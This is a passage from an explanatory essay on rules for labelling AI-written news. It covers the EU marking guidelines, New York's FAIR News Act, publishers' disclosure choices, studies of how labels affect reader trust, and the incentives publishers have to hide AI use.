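The machine-readable marks might be more useful than the visible labels for counting AI-written articles. Developers must add the marks whether or not an editor later reviews the text, and Munch reports that developers who sign the code also promise to provide a tool for detecting them. Researchers could use such a tool to look for AI text in newspapers that don't have to label it. They would still miss text from developers who ignore the rule, and probably articles that an editor has thoroughly rewritten.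 They could also miss translated articles, because the guidelines exempt AI translations from marking.

### New York's FAIR News Act

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would require labels on AI-written news. The Senate passed it 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* says no other state bill on AI in the news media has advanced as far.

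The first version of the New York bill, on the State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) page, also had sections on workplace protections and on telling news workers about AI. The version that passed covers only transparency and its enforcement. It would require a conspicuous label at the top of any news content "substantially" created by generative AI, according to *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the bill. The state's attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones.

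The bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration, which in the United States depends on how much of it a person created. New York therefore considers whether a person wrote the article, while the EU considers whether a person checked it. If the invented newspaper's editor verified every fact in the 100 AI drafts but left the wording alone, the EU would not require labels on them. New York probably would, because checking a fact doesn't make someone the author of the sentence. The New York rule would then require labels on 500 of the 1,000 articles instead of 400.

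The bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on 1 October 2026. In November, Hochul vetoed a different bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate output. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she feared it might violate free-speech protections, partly because it also covered artistic work. That objection applies less to a bill limited to news, but regulating the press raises its own free-speech questions. Hochul could also sign the bill in return for later changes. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reports that she made such deals on at least five of the 61 bills she decided that month.

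### What publishers choose to tell readers

Without a legal requirement, publishers set their own rules, which differ widely. *Fortune* tells readers that AI helps draft some of its stories, Decrypt discloses automation in the byline, and Seeking Alpha bans AI writing by contributors. Most of the newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked had published no policy.

By August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* had published an opinion piece by Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire former hedge fund manager, criticising the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. Roush (2026), in *WSJ op-ed from hedge fund manager written by AI*, reports that readers posted Pangram results labelling the piece AI-written, and that Druckenmiller told the news site NOTUS "of course I used AI". He compared it to using a calculator.

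Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, defended publishing the piece without a notice. In a statement quoted in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), he called AI a "fact of modern life" that people will use for research, grammar and editing. The important thing to him was that the article reflected Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

This reasoning works better for opinion than for news. Druckenmiller can tell from reading a draft whether it expresses his view of the bond market, but a reporter reading an AI draft about a council meeting has to check the quotations against a recording or transcript to know whether they are real. Even in an opinion piece, the author may agree with a draft whose figures are wrong.

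### What a label does to trust

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made participants rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants responded this way because they assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision.

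Readers who assume that nobody checked a labeled article would be roughly right under the EU rule, because publishers can leave the label off text that someone has checked. Under New York's rule they would often be wrong, and would distrust some articles that an editor had verified.

In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, Toff and Simon (2024) showed Americans AI-generated news articles with and without a label. Participants trusted the labelled articles less, although they didn't rate them as less accurate or less fair. Most of this difference in trust disappeared when the labelled articles also listed their sources. A publisher that has to label an article could therefore limit the loss of trust by listing its sources.

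The amount of detail in the notice could matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared articles with no notice, a one-line notice and a detailed notice in an experiment with only 40 participants. Trust scores and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed notice, yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it.

Larger surveys also find strong demand for openness. In 2024 Trusting News, an American project that helps newsrooms earn trust, reported that about 94% of more than 6,000 respondents wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI. Newsrooms had invited their own audiences to take part, so the respondents probably care more about journalism than most people do. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative cites a 2025 Trusting News report in which more than 60% said news organisations should use AI only if they have clear ethical guidelines. But someone could want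 such guidelines without wanting a label on every article.

Wanting labels is consistent with trusting labelled articles less, just as people may want ingredient lists on food so that they can avoid certain ingredients.

### Why staying silent can pay

If a label makes readers trust a publisher less and hardly anyone notices when it is missing, the publisher has a reason to leave it off. A fine removes that reason only if it is large and likely enough to outweigh the lost revenue. Suppose a label would cut an article's revenue from $50 to $45. With New York's $5,000 fine for repeat offences, hiding the AI use would pay only if the chance of a fine were below one in 1,000. A local newspaper with a known address might not take that risk, but the hidden owner of an overseas site probably would.

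Fines under the EU AI Act's labelling rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, so a small publisher would pay at most 3% of its turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. If labelling every article cut that publisher's revenue by 5%, paying the maximum fine once a year would cost it less than complying. Authorities would have to fine it repeatedly, or use their other powers, to make the rule effective.

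A publisher in the EU can also avoid the label by checking its articles, but checking costs far more than labeling. The AI article in the earlier example costs $2.25 and breaks even at 450 views. If an editor paid $30 an hour spends 20 minutes checking it, the cost rises to $12.25 and the article needs 2,450 views to break even. If the owner labels it instead and loses 5% of the revenue, it needs about 474. A content farm that wanted to obey the law would therefore label its articles rather than check them.

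### Labels or editorial responsibility

Supporters of labels say that readers have a right to know how their news was made. The Writers Guild of America, East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026) presents the New York bill as a way to restore trust in professional journalism. The experiments suggest that labels would lower trust in the labelled articles, at least at first, though trust in unlabelled articles could rise if readers believed that publishers obeyed the rule. Accuracy is a better argument for labels. Russell and colleagues found factual errors far more often in AI-generated newspaper articles than in human-written ones, so a label would give readers useful information.

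The R Street Institute raises several objections to the New York bill. The bill doesn't define "substantially", so an editor can't tell whether a machine translation or summary needs a label. The copyright exemption would make newsrooms answer an unsettled legal question for each article. Large publishers can pay lawyers to do that, but small ones might label everything to be safe or give up useful tools. If they labelled everything, readers would learn little from the labels, and counting them would overestimate how much news is AI-written.

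The institute also argues that the bill is probably unconstitutional because the US Supreme Court has long held that government may not intrude on the editorial process. New York's publishers and broadcasters presented lawmakers with a similar argument. They have an interest in avoiding the rule, but the constitutional question is serious.

A broader objection is that who takes responsibility for an article matters more than which tool wrote it. Gigot's defence of the Druckenmiller article relies on this idea, as does the EU's exception. The objection has some force, because people also publish careless or invented stories, and a label wouldn't make the owner of a content farm correct a false one.

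But responsibility helps readers only if someone has checked the article. Many of the faulty AI articles that Russell and colleagues found came from newspapers with a named publisher. The EU rule improves on Gigot's principle by requiring a real review as well as a responsible person. However, outsiders can't see the review, so they can't tell whether a newspaper checked an unlabelled AI article or broke the law. *AI-generated journalism* (2024), an academic analysis written before the guidelines, warned that Article 50 left many uncertainties and might do too little to protect people from manipulation. The guidelines have since defined what counts as a review, but authorities will still need newsroom records to find out whether one took place.
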